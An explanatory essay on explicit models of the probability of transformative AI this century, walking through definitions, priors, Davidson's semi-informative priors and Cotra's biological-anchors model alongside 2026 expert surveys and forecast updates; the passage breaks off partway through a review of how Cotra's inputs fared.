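# Explicit models of the probability of transformative AI this century, and how far their results should change beliefs

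## What is being estimated, and what an explicit model adds

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive using explicit models, which are written sets of assumptions, quantities and rules from which anyone can calculate a probability or a date. The best-known models, published since 2020, give probabilities ranging from less than 1% by 2043 to near certainty before 2100. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about technology and economics, but a good deal of it arises because the modellers asked different questions.

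### One name for several events

The term "transformative AI" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, then gives a longer definition that AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do, without human help, everything scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. It could do the work that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that is advanced enough to drive the transition itself.

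He wanted a looser term than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine able to do any intellectual task a person can. A system that sped up science enormously and did little else would count as transformative without being AGI. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that older terms direct most of the concern to systems that are human-like or very general. The threshold for "transformative" is still high. Open Philanthropy published a note to warn readers that it meant something far larger than what people usually call a "4th industrial revolution".

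"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is hard to check, though. By rough historical estimates, the world economy almost tripled between 1760 and 1840 and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, so one could argue that ordinary computers already qualify. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, proposed a numerical definition: software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%, if people used it wherever it was profitable. This is easier to check, but it can miss slow changes. An economy that grew by 1% a year for another century and a half could end up unrecognisable, with machines in charge of it, without ever meeting Cotra's definition.

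Other definitions leave growth out. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) uses the term PASTA for systems that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Some definitions are based on labour instead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The strictest labour definitions in use require AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below human cost.

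The choice among these definitions can change a forecaster's probability a lot even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to the automation of research by 2050. She expects power stations, factories and permits to lag behind the laboratory, so she gives only 50% to growth above 30% a year by 2050, *given* that research has been automated by then. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one event supposing that another has happened. Multiplying the two gives 30% for explosive growth by 2050, leaving aside any route that bypasses automated research. If she gives 40%, on the same supposition, to machines doing nearly all valuable work for what human workers cost, that event gets 24%. She could honestly report 60%, 30% or 24% as her probability of "transformative AI by 2050".

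Real surveys show a similar effect, though less cleanly. AI Impacts, a group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and also when every occupation would be automatable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest round the researchers' 50% date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of the definition, because it is hard to see which occupations could not be automated for another 56 years if machines already did every task better and more cheaply. Some of the gap must come from the wording, but AI Impacts does not know why it is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found evidence that the task figures have been reported far more widely, so readers mostly see the earlier date.

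One person's definition can also change over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, noted in a 2023 review of forecasts that Cotra's median date went from 2052 in her original model to 2040 in her personal update two years later. One reason was that she used a less demanding definition of "transformative" in the update.

### Dates, starting points and two kinds of view

Most of the models give a cumulative probability, which is the probability that the event has happened by a given year, so it can only rise or stay flat over time. Karnofsky's own figures in 2021 were more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He therefore put about 17% on the event happening between 2060 and 2100, and about a third on it happening later or never.

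The probability of transformative AI by 2043 does not determine the probability by 2100. If the chance were the same every year from 2027 on, 1% by 2043 would imply only about 4% by 2100, and two-thirds by 2100 would imply about 22% by 2043. But few people who think about the subject believe the yearly chance is constant. One model in Epoch's review, of whole brain emulation (the detailed simulation of a human brain on a computer), gave 1% by 2030, 25% by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Someone could therefore accept every figure in a pessimistic case about 2043 and still think transformative AI likely within the century.

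Before looking at the particulars of a case, a forecaster needs a starting probability, which statisticians call a prior. Karnofsky gives the example of a founder who says her startup will be the next Google. There are perhaps millions of startups, and almost none become anything like Google, so suppose the prior is one in a million. If she then shows sales figures of a kind that is a thousand times as common among future Googles as among other startups, her chances rise to about one in a thousand. That is a huge increase, but she is still very unlikely to succeed.

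A prior depends on which question one asks. Karnofsky asks how likely it is that any given century is the most important one in history. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, there are tens of millions of centuries, and the prior is below one in ten million. If one asks instead when humanity will launch a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation, and allows that this could well happen within the next 100,000 years, the prior for a given century is about one in a thousand. Both are reasonable starting points, but they differ by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

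A related distinction is between the inside view, which is a forecast from the workings of the case at hand, and the outside view, which is a forecast from the record of similar cases. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view when they list the jobs, add up the days and arrive at six weeks. If they instead ask how long the last ten kitchens in their street took, and hear four months, they are taking the outside view. For AI, an outside-view model might use the number of years in which researchers have tried and failed, or how often the world economy's growth rate has jumped in the past. An inside-view model uses inputs such as the cost of computing and the efficiency of algorithms.

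Epoch found that the inside-view models gave earlier dates than the outside-view models. Its explanation is that the inside-view models extend trends whose causes people already understand, while the outside-view models leave a lot of probability for arrival centuries from now, which would correspond to worlds where AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs. The two kinds of model therefore disagree mostly about whether AI still needs something unknown, and more data on the known trends would not settle that.

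### What a model returns and what a person believes

A model output is the probability that the calculation returns. An overall probability is what a person believes after weighing that output with everything else they know, so it can reasonably be far from the output of any one model. In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at two-thirds. The table setting out his reasons included one model with 20% for the same date, another with about 80%, and a survey that implied about 70%. He used his judgment, rather than a formula, to decide how much weight to give each one.

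In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI itself. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that this meant AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) admit in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They changed their forecasts within days of METR's report, when they had only tentative ideas about which part of the model was wrong. If METR's estimate is sound, I think they were right to change their forecasts before they had diagnosed the model, because the model was only one of the reasons for their beliefs and METR's estimate was a better one.

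Epoch built its review around this distinction, dividing forecasts into two groups. The first contains explicit models, which help a reader form a prior. The second contains surveys, forecasting platforms and the stated views of individuals. Epoch treated these as closer to a final belief, because the people behind them may already have taken the models and other evidence into account. Combining the groups carelessly counts the same evidence twice. For example, Cotra's model is in the first group, and her personal forecast, which she derived from the model, is in the second. A reader who shifted towards the model's result, then shifted again by the same amount on hearing her personal forecast, would have shifted too far.

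Karnofsky complained in 2016 that experts in surveys were giving more or less off-the-cuff answers, with little attempt to model the key factors or break the question into pieces that someone could investigate. He later gave a more personal reason for building explicit models, which was that he and his colleagues had suspected for years that this might be the most important century and wanted to find out whether they were wrong. They talked to AI researchers and economists but made no progress, because they couldn't state the case precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So Open Philanthropy wrote long technical reports and paid machine-learning researchers to review the one on computing and economists to review the one on growth.

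The brain-emulation model is a small example of what an explicit model adds. It splits the question of when emulation will arrive into four: when the hardware will exist, when some project will have the money for it, when scanners will be sharp enough, and when neuroscientists will be able to interpret a scan. The computer draws a date for each at random from a range the modeller has chosen, takes the latest of the four because emulation needs them all, and repeats this many times. The share of runs in which emulation arrives by 2050 is the model's probability of emulation by 2050.

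An engineer can now dispute the hardware dates without having an opinion about neuroscience. Readers can see that the model draws the four dates independently and can object, as Epoch does, that better scanners would probably speed up neuroscience too. They can also change one range at a time to learn which ranges matter. Epoch reports that the result is very sensitive to some of the dates, and that those dates come from the author's subjective distributions. The estimate therefore still depends on judgement, but readers can see where the author guessed and substitute a different guess.

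### The beliefs a model would have to move

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, is the best recent measure of what informed people believe about the whole century. Its panel consists of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at prediction. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, as defined above. If that happens, the experts' median forecast for the year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

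The dates are conditional, so the forecast doesn't quite mean that "experts expect AGI by 2050", though people will quote it that way. Multiplying by the probability of the condition gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds year in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians of separate answers don't multiply exactly. The question is also about what panelists will say, which could lag behind the event or run ahead of it. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute had to correct its presentation of an earlier wave because of a confusion of this kind.

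Most other recent forecasts give earlier dates, and hardly any two concern the same event. The 2042 date for every task comes from a December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, and AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented among them. In February 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*. In October, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities was two to three years away, as Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reports. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers the same month, described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists. In that poll, AGI meant matching a well-trained person across a wide range of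 intellectual tasks, a much lower bar than the Institute's.

The earliest forecast dates are for the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues now all think that, barring a deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their individual probabilities that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. Outsiders can't check the estimate that set off the latest revisions, because Anthropic redacted the most important data in METR's report (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026).

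The slower forecasters have also been wrong recently. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Errors over 18 months are weak evidence about 2100, but they make me doubt that the Institute's medians are too early.

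Even if those medians are taken at face value, a model that gives near certainty by 2100 could raise them by only about 20 points. A model that gives under 1% by 2043 would require a larger change. Linear interpolation between the Institute's dates puts its median expert at roughly 27% by 2043, so to accept the lower figure she would have to give up nearly all of that probability or decide that the model is about a different event.

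## Davidson's estimate from the years without success

The 20% by 2100 that Karnofsky weighed in 2021 came from Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published that year. Davidson asks what someone should believe if she went into isolation in 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field. Each year she learns how many AI researchers there are, how much computation they used, and whether anyone has built AGI yet. She knows how long other ambitious research has taken, but nothing about what AI systems can do. By AGI he means a program or collection of programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

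### From Laplace's rule to Davidson's

The method starts from a puzzle posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all she knows is that it has risen on each of N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every value of that chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His rule of succession then gives a probability of (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the fraction of days with a sunrise after adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

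With AI, each year is a trial and every year so far has been a failure. There were 64 failures by the end of 2020, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2021 either, the chance for 2022 is 1 in 67, and so on. The probability of failing every year through 2100 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 144/145. This product simplifies to 65/145, or about 45%, so the probability of AGI by 2100 is about 55%.

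But the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson points out that anyone in 1956 would have known that ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly, and Laplace's rule leaves that knowledge out. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. With one-month trials instead of one-year trials, the probability of success within ten years rises from 91% to 99%.

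He therefore changed the imaginary part of the record. Let q be the first-trial probability, meaning the chance of success in the first year of trying. Let v be the number of imaginary successes, which he calls virtual successes. If v out of v/q imaginary trials succeeded, the fraction of successes is q. After n real failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

v / (v/q + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where q = 1/2 and v = 1. Davidson chooses q by asking how likely success would be over some span of years, such as the first century of effort. The length of a trial then no longer matters, because shorter trials get a smaller q.

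The value of v controls how fast failures lower the estimate. Starting from a chance of 1 in 100, a hundred failures lower it to 1 in 200 if v is 1, to 1 in 110 if v is 10, and to 1 in 1,100 if v is 0.1. A value of 10 would suit someone who had seen many similar projects and knew how hard they were, while 0.1 would suit someone who expected AGI to be either very easy or very hard. Davidson thinks we know too little to justify either, so he prefers values from 0.5 to 1 and mostly uses 1. This choice matters more over long periods. If q is 1/100, reducing v from 1 to 0.5 lowers the probability of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

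### Why the first-trial probability decides the answer

Davidson's central choice for q is 1/300 rather than 1/2. With v still at 1, the chance of AGI in 2021 becomes 1 in 364. The probability of failing every year through 2100 is 363/443, or 82%, so the probability of AGI by 2100 is 18%. Two people who agree about the method and the historical record can still get 55% and 18% because they disagree about how hard AGI should have looked in 1956.

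The table gives the results for other values of q, with v = 1 and yearly trials from 1956. The last column assumes that 2026 also ends without AGI.

| First-trial probability | AGI by 2036, calculated from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2100, calculated from the end of 2020 | AGI by 2100, calculated from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 55% | 51% |
| 1/50 | 12% | 41% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% | 30% |
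| 1/300 | 4% | 18% | 17% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 1/3000 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |

If q is 1/300, six more years without success lower the probability by only about 1.4 percentage points. Most of that drop comes from having six fewer years left before 2100. The fall in the yearly chance, from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, accounts for about a fifth of a point.

This is because someone who starts with q = 1/300 expects a long wait. When v is 1, the odds of success reach even after 1/q − 1 years, which is 299 years here, so in 1956 she would have put even odds on AGI by 2255. Neither 64 nor 70 years of failure would surprise her much.

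Davidson finds that decades of failed attempts to build AGI tend to keep the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 15%, but don't justify a probability below about 5%. This undercuts the common sceptical argument that AGI must be far off because those attempts failed. Anyone whose probability is much lower than 5% must have thought from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on evidence about AI systems themselves.

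### Where one in three hundred comes from

To choose q, Davidson used reference classes, which are groups of past cases that resemble AGI in some relevant way. He gave most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was explicitly trying to develop. He lists 11 that succeeded, with a median completion time of 75 years. Some breakthroughs came faster. Davidson's shorter *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* notes that physicists didn't know about the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945.

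A list of successes makes research look easier than it is, so Davidson made a rough allowance for that. His conservative estimate was a 25% chance of success within 100 years (q = 1/300), and his optimistic estimate was a 50% chance within 50 years (q = 1/50). He thought values of q below 1/3000 would be hard to justify.

The next two classes put upper limits on q. One consists of technologies that transformed work and society, of which he counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He assumes that such changes are more likely when technology is advancing faster, as it is now, so his upper limit of about 1/130 is much higher than two in ten thousand years would suggest. The other class consists of technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. If ten of them would be transformative and each had a high q, we should expect several to arrive within a few decades. He finds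 that implausible, so he sets a limit of about 1/100.

For the last class, he used AI Impacts' finding that mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures each year. These are his best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise useful guide with diagrams, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is his result for AGI by 2036 with yearly trials. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about a 48% chance of AGI by 2100.

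Reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. Including these would lower q a lot. Davidson has a decent reason to give them little weight, since most experts think AGI is feasible and human beings are already an example of general intelligence. But that only shows that AGI is possible, and it could still be much harder than most feasible goals. We can't infer from a list of 11 successes how many feasible goals scientists pursued for a century without reaching them.

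To find out, Davidson suggests listing the central aims of many scientific fields and counting how often researchers achieved them, or testing the whole method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter. He left both to future research. He also says that he sometimes constrained the inputs using his sense of what final probability would be reasonable. There is nothing wrong with that, but it makes a reasonable-looking answer weak evidence that the inputs were right.

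### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year in which ten people work on AI should presumably count less than a year in which thousands do. Davidson therefore also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far. He used percentages because he was unsure of even the order of magnitude of the effort AGI would take.

A standard economic model of research supports this choice. In the model, the level of technology A grows at a rate of δLA^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant and φ is less than 1. It follows that A is proportional to a power of R, the total researcher-years so far, so each 1% increase in R raises A by the same percentage, however large R is. If each of these increases in A is equally likely to produce AGI, so is each 1% increase in R.

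To get a first-trial probability for these new trials, Davidson assumed that his figure of 1/300 a year was right for a field growing at a typical 4.3% a year. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing at about 11% a year, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years to 2020 then count as about 159 failures, and the 16 years to 2036 as about 40 new trials. The probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%, which is less than a factor of two and a half because faster growth also means more past failures.

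He defined computation trials similarly, as 1% increases in the largest amount of computation used to develop one AI system. This required him to estimate how much additional computation is equivalent to a given increase in research. OpenAI had found that seven years of better algorithms reduced the computation needed to reach the same performance on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44, which is about five and a half doublings. Researcher-years had roughly doubled over that time, so Davidson treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computation.

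That gave 7% by 2036 if the largest training run then costs $100 million, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. He then averaged in some rules that use estimates of the computation in a human brain or in evolution, and arrived at 15%. This is the highest estimate from his three counts and also the most speculative, because the exchange rate comes from a single test.

The choice of starting date has a modest effect on the estimate. One could argue that AI researchers had no real chance before about 2000, when a billion dollars could first buy hardware comparable to the brain. Dropping the earlier failures raises the yearly-trial result for 2036 from 9% to 12% if q is 1/100, but makes almost no difference if q is 1/1000.

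Counting every year since 5000 BC equally, on the view that people have tried to automate their work since then, gives about a 0.2% probability of AGI by 2036. This assumes that AGI was as likely to be built in any ancient year as in a modern one. Davidson instead gave earlier years less weight, based on population, economic growth or technological progress. With this weighting, the years before 1956 count as only about 140 to 220 trials, and with q = 1/300 the probability of AGI by 2036 is about 3%.

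### Combining the rules

In his central estimate, Davidson combined three ways of counting, by years, researchers and computation. He gave each an initial weight of 30%, and gave the remaining 10% to AGI being impossible. He chose these weights by intuition, then adjusted them for how well each possibility fitted the failures so far.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two yearly rules, one with q = 1/100 and the other with q = 1/1000. The chance of 64 straight failures was 61% under the first rule and 94% under the second, so after those failures the weights should be 39% and 61%. The hypothesis that AGI is impossible gains weight in the same way, but slowly. If the only alternative is a yearly rule with q = 1/300, the weight on impossibility would rise from 20% in 1956 to 23% in 2020.

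Davidson's combined estimate is about 8% by 2036 and about 20% by 2100. His low estimates for those years are 1% and 5%, and his high estimates are 18% and 35%. The low estimates combine a small q with a 20% initial weight on impossibility, no computation trials and slower growth. The high estimates combine a large q with late starting dates and a $100 billion training run. He considers both ends fairly extreme, because each requires several separate inputs to push the estimate in the same direction.

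The central estimate is 8% for the 16 years to 2036, and it rises by only about 12 percentage points over the next 64 years. This is because Davidson assumed that growth in the number of researchers would slow to about 4% a year after 2036, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion and then stop growing. A reader who expects either input to grow faster should get a higher probability for 2100 from the same method.

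He also calculated how his estimate would change if nobody had built AGI by 2025. His central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%, a much bigger change than six failures make to the figure for 2100. He expected computation to grow so quickly that many of the trials before 2036 fell in the years just after 2020. Those years have now passed without AGI by his definition, so the 8% is out of date even for someone who accepts the rest of his model.

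### Is success equally likely in every trial?

Davidson's formula puts the chance of AGI highest in the first year and lowers it after every failure. But nobody could have built AGI in 1957, because researchers had to invent many other things first, so the real chance must have started near zero and risen.

He answers this by building versions in which AGI needs several independent achievements. He keeps the probability of success in the first 100 years the same, so only the timing changes. With q = 1/300 in the original model, the probability of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if AGI needs two achievements, and to 6.9% if it needs a hundred. When the steps must come one after another, the yearly chances are also within a factor of two of the original after about 50 years. He concludes that his inputs matter much more than the assumption of equal chances, though he admits he tested only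 a few alternatives.

This works only because the models contain no information about how many achievements are still missing, which leaves open that there is just one. If we knew that three independent problems were still unsolved after 64 years, the probability of solving all three by 2036 would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous q = 1/2 for each problem. By 2120 it would be 22%.

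That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the problems are independent, which means that we learn nothing about how hard the last three are from solving the other 997. This is hard to believe about AI, where one method often helps with many tasks. Still, the example shows that the reply justifies keeping Davidson's figure only for someone who doesn't know what remains to be done.

### What someone who has seen the systems of 2026 can use

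Davidson deliberately left out what AI systems can do, how quickly they are improving and what AI researchers predict, because he wanted a starting point that didn't depend on anyone's opinion about which steps remain. The drawback is that the woman in isolation would get almost the same note in 2026 as in 1966, with bigger numbers for researchers and computation and the same statement that AGI hasn't been developed yet.

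Davidson says that such a starting point isn't worth constructing when better evidence is available. For example, nobody should estimate the next iPhone's release date this way once Apple has announced it. In 2021 he thought the evidence he had left out should lower the probability of AGI in the next few years, since AI systems were nowhere near able to do things like run a company or conduct scientific research. That is much harder to say now if METR is right about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work.

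A reader can still start from Davidson's 17% probability of AGI by 2100, which is odds of about 1 to 5, and update it on what she has seen. Suppose she thinks that systems like those of 2026 are ten times as likely to appear in a world that gets AGI by 2100 as in one that doesn't. Her odds become 2 to 1, or 67%. She would need a factor of 20 to reach 80%, the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives for a similar event.

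A factor of 10 or 20 doesn't seem too high, though AI could also get this far and then stall for a century on an obstacle nobody has thought of. Any factor of that size affects the answer more than all the years of failure do, which helps explain why this model gets little weight compared with others. The choice of q still matters, however. With a factor of 10, the probability by 2100 is 41% if q is 1/1000 and 81% if q is 1/100.

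She should also avoid counting the growth of the field twice. If she starts from the researcher or computation trials, her starting probability already reflects that growth, so she should not raise it again because AI companies are hiring more people and buying more chips.

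## Cotra's comparison of the computation needed with the computation affordable

Davidson's isolated woman learns each year how much computation AI researchers have used, but she has no idea how much they will need. Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate that amount and the year in which someone could pay for it. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked readers not to share the main graphs widely because the work was unfinished and might well contain errors. The report still became very influential. Karnofsky called it the forecast he found most informative about transformative AI, and later defended it in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* after the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole method.

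The report is usually known as Bio Anchors, because it uses biology to guess how much computation AI needs. The idea is older than Cotra's report. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) recounts that in 1988 Hans Moravec used the number of operations per second in a human brain to predict that AGI would arrive in 2010. By 1999 he had moved the date to 2040. Cotra's main change was to estimate the computation needed to *train* something like a brain, which is far more than the computation needed to run one.

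Cotra asked when an AI project might be able to afford to train a "transformative model", a single model that would be transformative once many copies of it were running. The question covers only one route to transformative AI, training a very large model with methods like those of 2020. Someone might find a cheaper route sooner. But a project that could afford the computation might still lack something else it needed, or a government might stop it. She therefore thought her model gave probabilities too high for early dates and too low for late ones.

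### The calculation

The model has four steps:

1. Choose a probability distribution for the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) needed to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms.
2. For each later year, estimate how far better algorithms will have reduced that number.
3. Estimate how many operations the largest project could buy that year, by multiplying its budget by the number of operations a dollar buys.
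4. Find the share of the distribution that the project could afford. That share is the model's probability for that year.

Halving the operations needed has the same effect as doubling the operations a project can buy. Modellers therefore often combine the two into effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. Davidson's later report for Open Philanthropy writes it as a product:

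effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If all three factors double, effective compute rises eightfold. Small errors in their yearly growth rates therefore multiply, and the combined error compounds every year.

### Six guesses at the requirement

The table shows Cotra's anchors, with the medians and weights that Epoch AI gives in its visual guide to the report.

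| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a human brain performs by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | Each example lasts from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | Each example lasts from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
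| Brain-sized network, long horizon | Each example lasts from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all of these anchors are far too low. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because human-made machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. That anchor also implied a substantial chance that a system on the scale of AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft II, would already be transformative.

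For the brain-sized networks, she estimated the training computation as

F × H × K × P^α

Here P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. K and α describe how training data has to grow with the size of the network, so K × P^α is roughly the number of examples it needs. H is the length of each example in subjective seconds, and F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is about three or four words for a language model.

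Cotra calls H the effective horizon length. It measures how much experience a network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time if the task is to predict the next word, but might take months if the task is to run a company. Multiplying H by a thousand multiplies the training computation by a thousand, so networks of the same size can need very different amounts. Cotra named the horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and her weights on short, medium and long horizons are a judgement about what kind of training will be necessary.

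The evolution anchor is a cruder estimate. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing around 10⁴ operations per second. Together they would perform about 10²⁵ operations per second. Over several hundred million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to about 10⁴¹ operations.

*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that this counts only what happened inside nervous systems, when repeating evolution on a computer would also require simulating the creatures' environment. Cotra had considered this and thought the environment would probably take less computation than the creatures, partly because today's game-playing agents use about as much computation as the games themselves. One commenter calculated that 40% more computation would provide the equivalent of a high-end graphics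 card for every ten-metre square of the Earth's surface. But if every worm needed a modest graphics card, the requirement would rise by about seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Even then, with Cotra's weights, the probability by 2100 would fall by at most ten percentage points, and the probability by 2036 would barely change. The objection does more to weaken the argument that evolution sets an upper limit on the computation needed, so that AI must come once people can afford to repeat evolution. Another commenter pointed out that intelligent beings only find themselves on planets where evolution produced intelligence, so Earth's path to it may have been unusually short.

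The economist David Roodman reviewed the draft in April 2020 and mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Cotra took a weighted mixture of the anchors, which treats them as rival hypotheses. If they were instead imperfect measurements of the same quantity, the standard Bayesian method would be to multiply their distributions together. The result would be much narrower, with a lower probability for 2036 and a higher one for 2100. But the anchors differ by a factor of ten trillion, so it is hard to see them as measurements of the same thing, and Cotra's wide mixture seems the safer choice.

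### What a project could afford

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. She assumed that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years and to level off after falling by a factor of a million. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors. Together, these assumptions make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year after 2025.

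With her best-guess inputs, the model gave about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded these results and also gave the most conservative and most aggressive answers that she thought someone could defend:

| Assumptions | Probability by 2036 | Probability by 2100 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% | 2090 |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% | 2050 |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% | 2040 |

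In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave her original estimate of the probability of transformative AI by 2036 as roughly 15%, slightly below the 18% in the table.

The aggressive probability is more than twenty times the conservative one for 2036, but only one and a half times as high for 2100. The gap between them shrinks less in percentage points, from 43 to 30, but the ratio of their odds still falls sharply, from about 40 to 6.

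The reason is that the amount of computation a project could afford by 2036 only just reaches the main group of anchors. Cotra's best guesses multiply out to roughly 10³¹ to 10³² operations at 2020 efficiency. That covers the lifetime anchor, some of the short-horizon anchor and the lower tails of a few others, which together make up her 18%. A thousand times as much computation would cover nearly all of the short-horizon and genome anchors and about half of the medium-horizon one, raising the probability to about 45%.

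By 2100, a project could afford more computation than the median requirement for every anchor except evolution. The weights on those other anchors add up to 80%, almost exactly the model's estimate. A thousandfold change in affordable computation would then mainly affect the long-horizon and evolution anchors, which together have 30% of the weight. The estimate for 2100 is therefore more stable, but that is because it depends mostly on weights Cotra chose by judgement. Someone who reserved 40% instead of 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low could not get much above 60% from this model, however fast computation grew.

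The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model amounted to an assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. This objection is partly right about the forecast for 2100. Without the millionfold fall in prices after 2025, the computation affordable in 2100 would reach only the lower anchors, and the probability would be closer to 30% than 80%. Cotra considered her own price forecasts unreliable after 2040. The objection matters much less for the next ten years, because spending and algorithms have recently contributed more to the growth of effective compute than cheaper hardware has.

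### How the inputs fared

In February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, using data from Epoch and a 2025 recalculation by John Crox. He wrote that Cotra expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year and that it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

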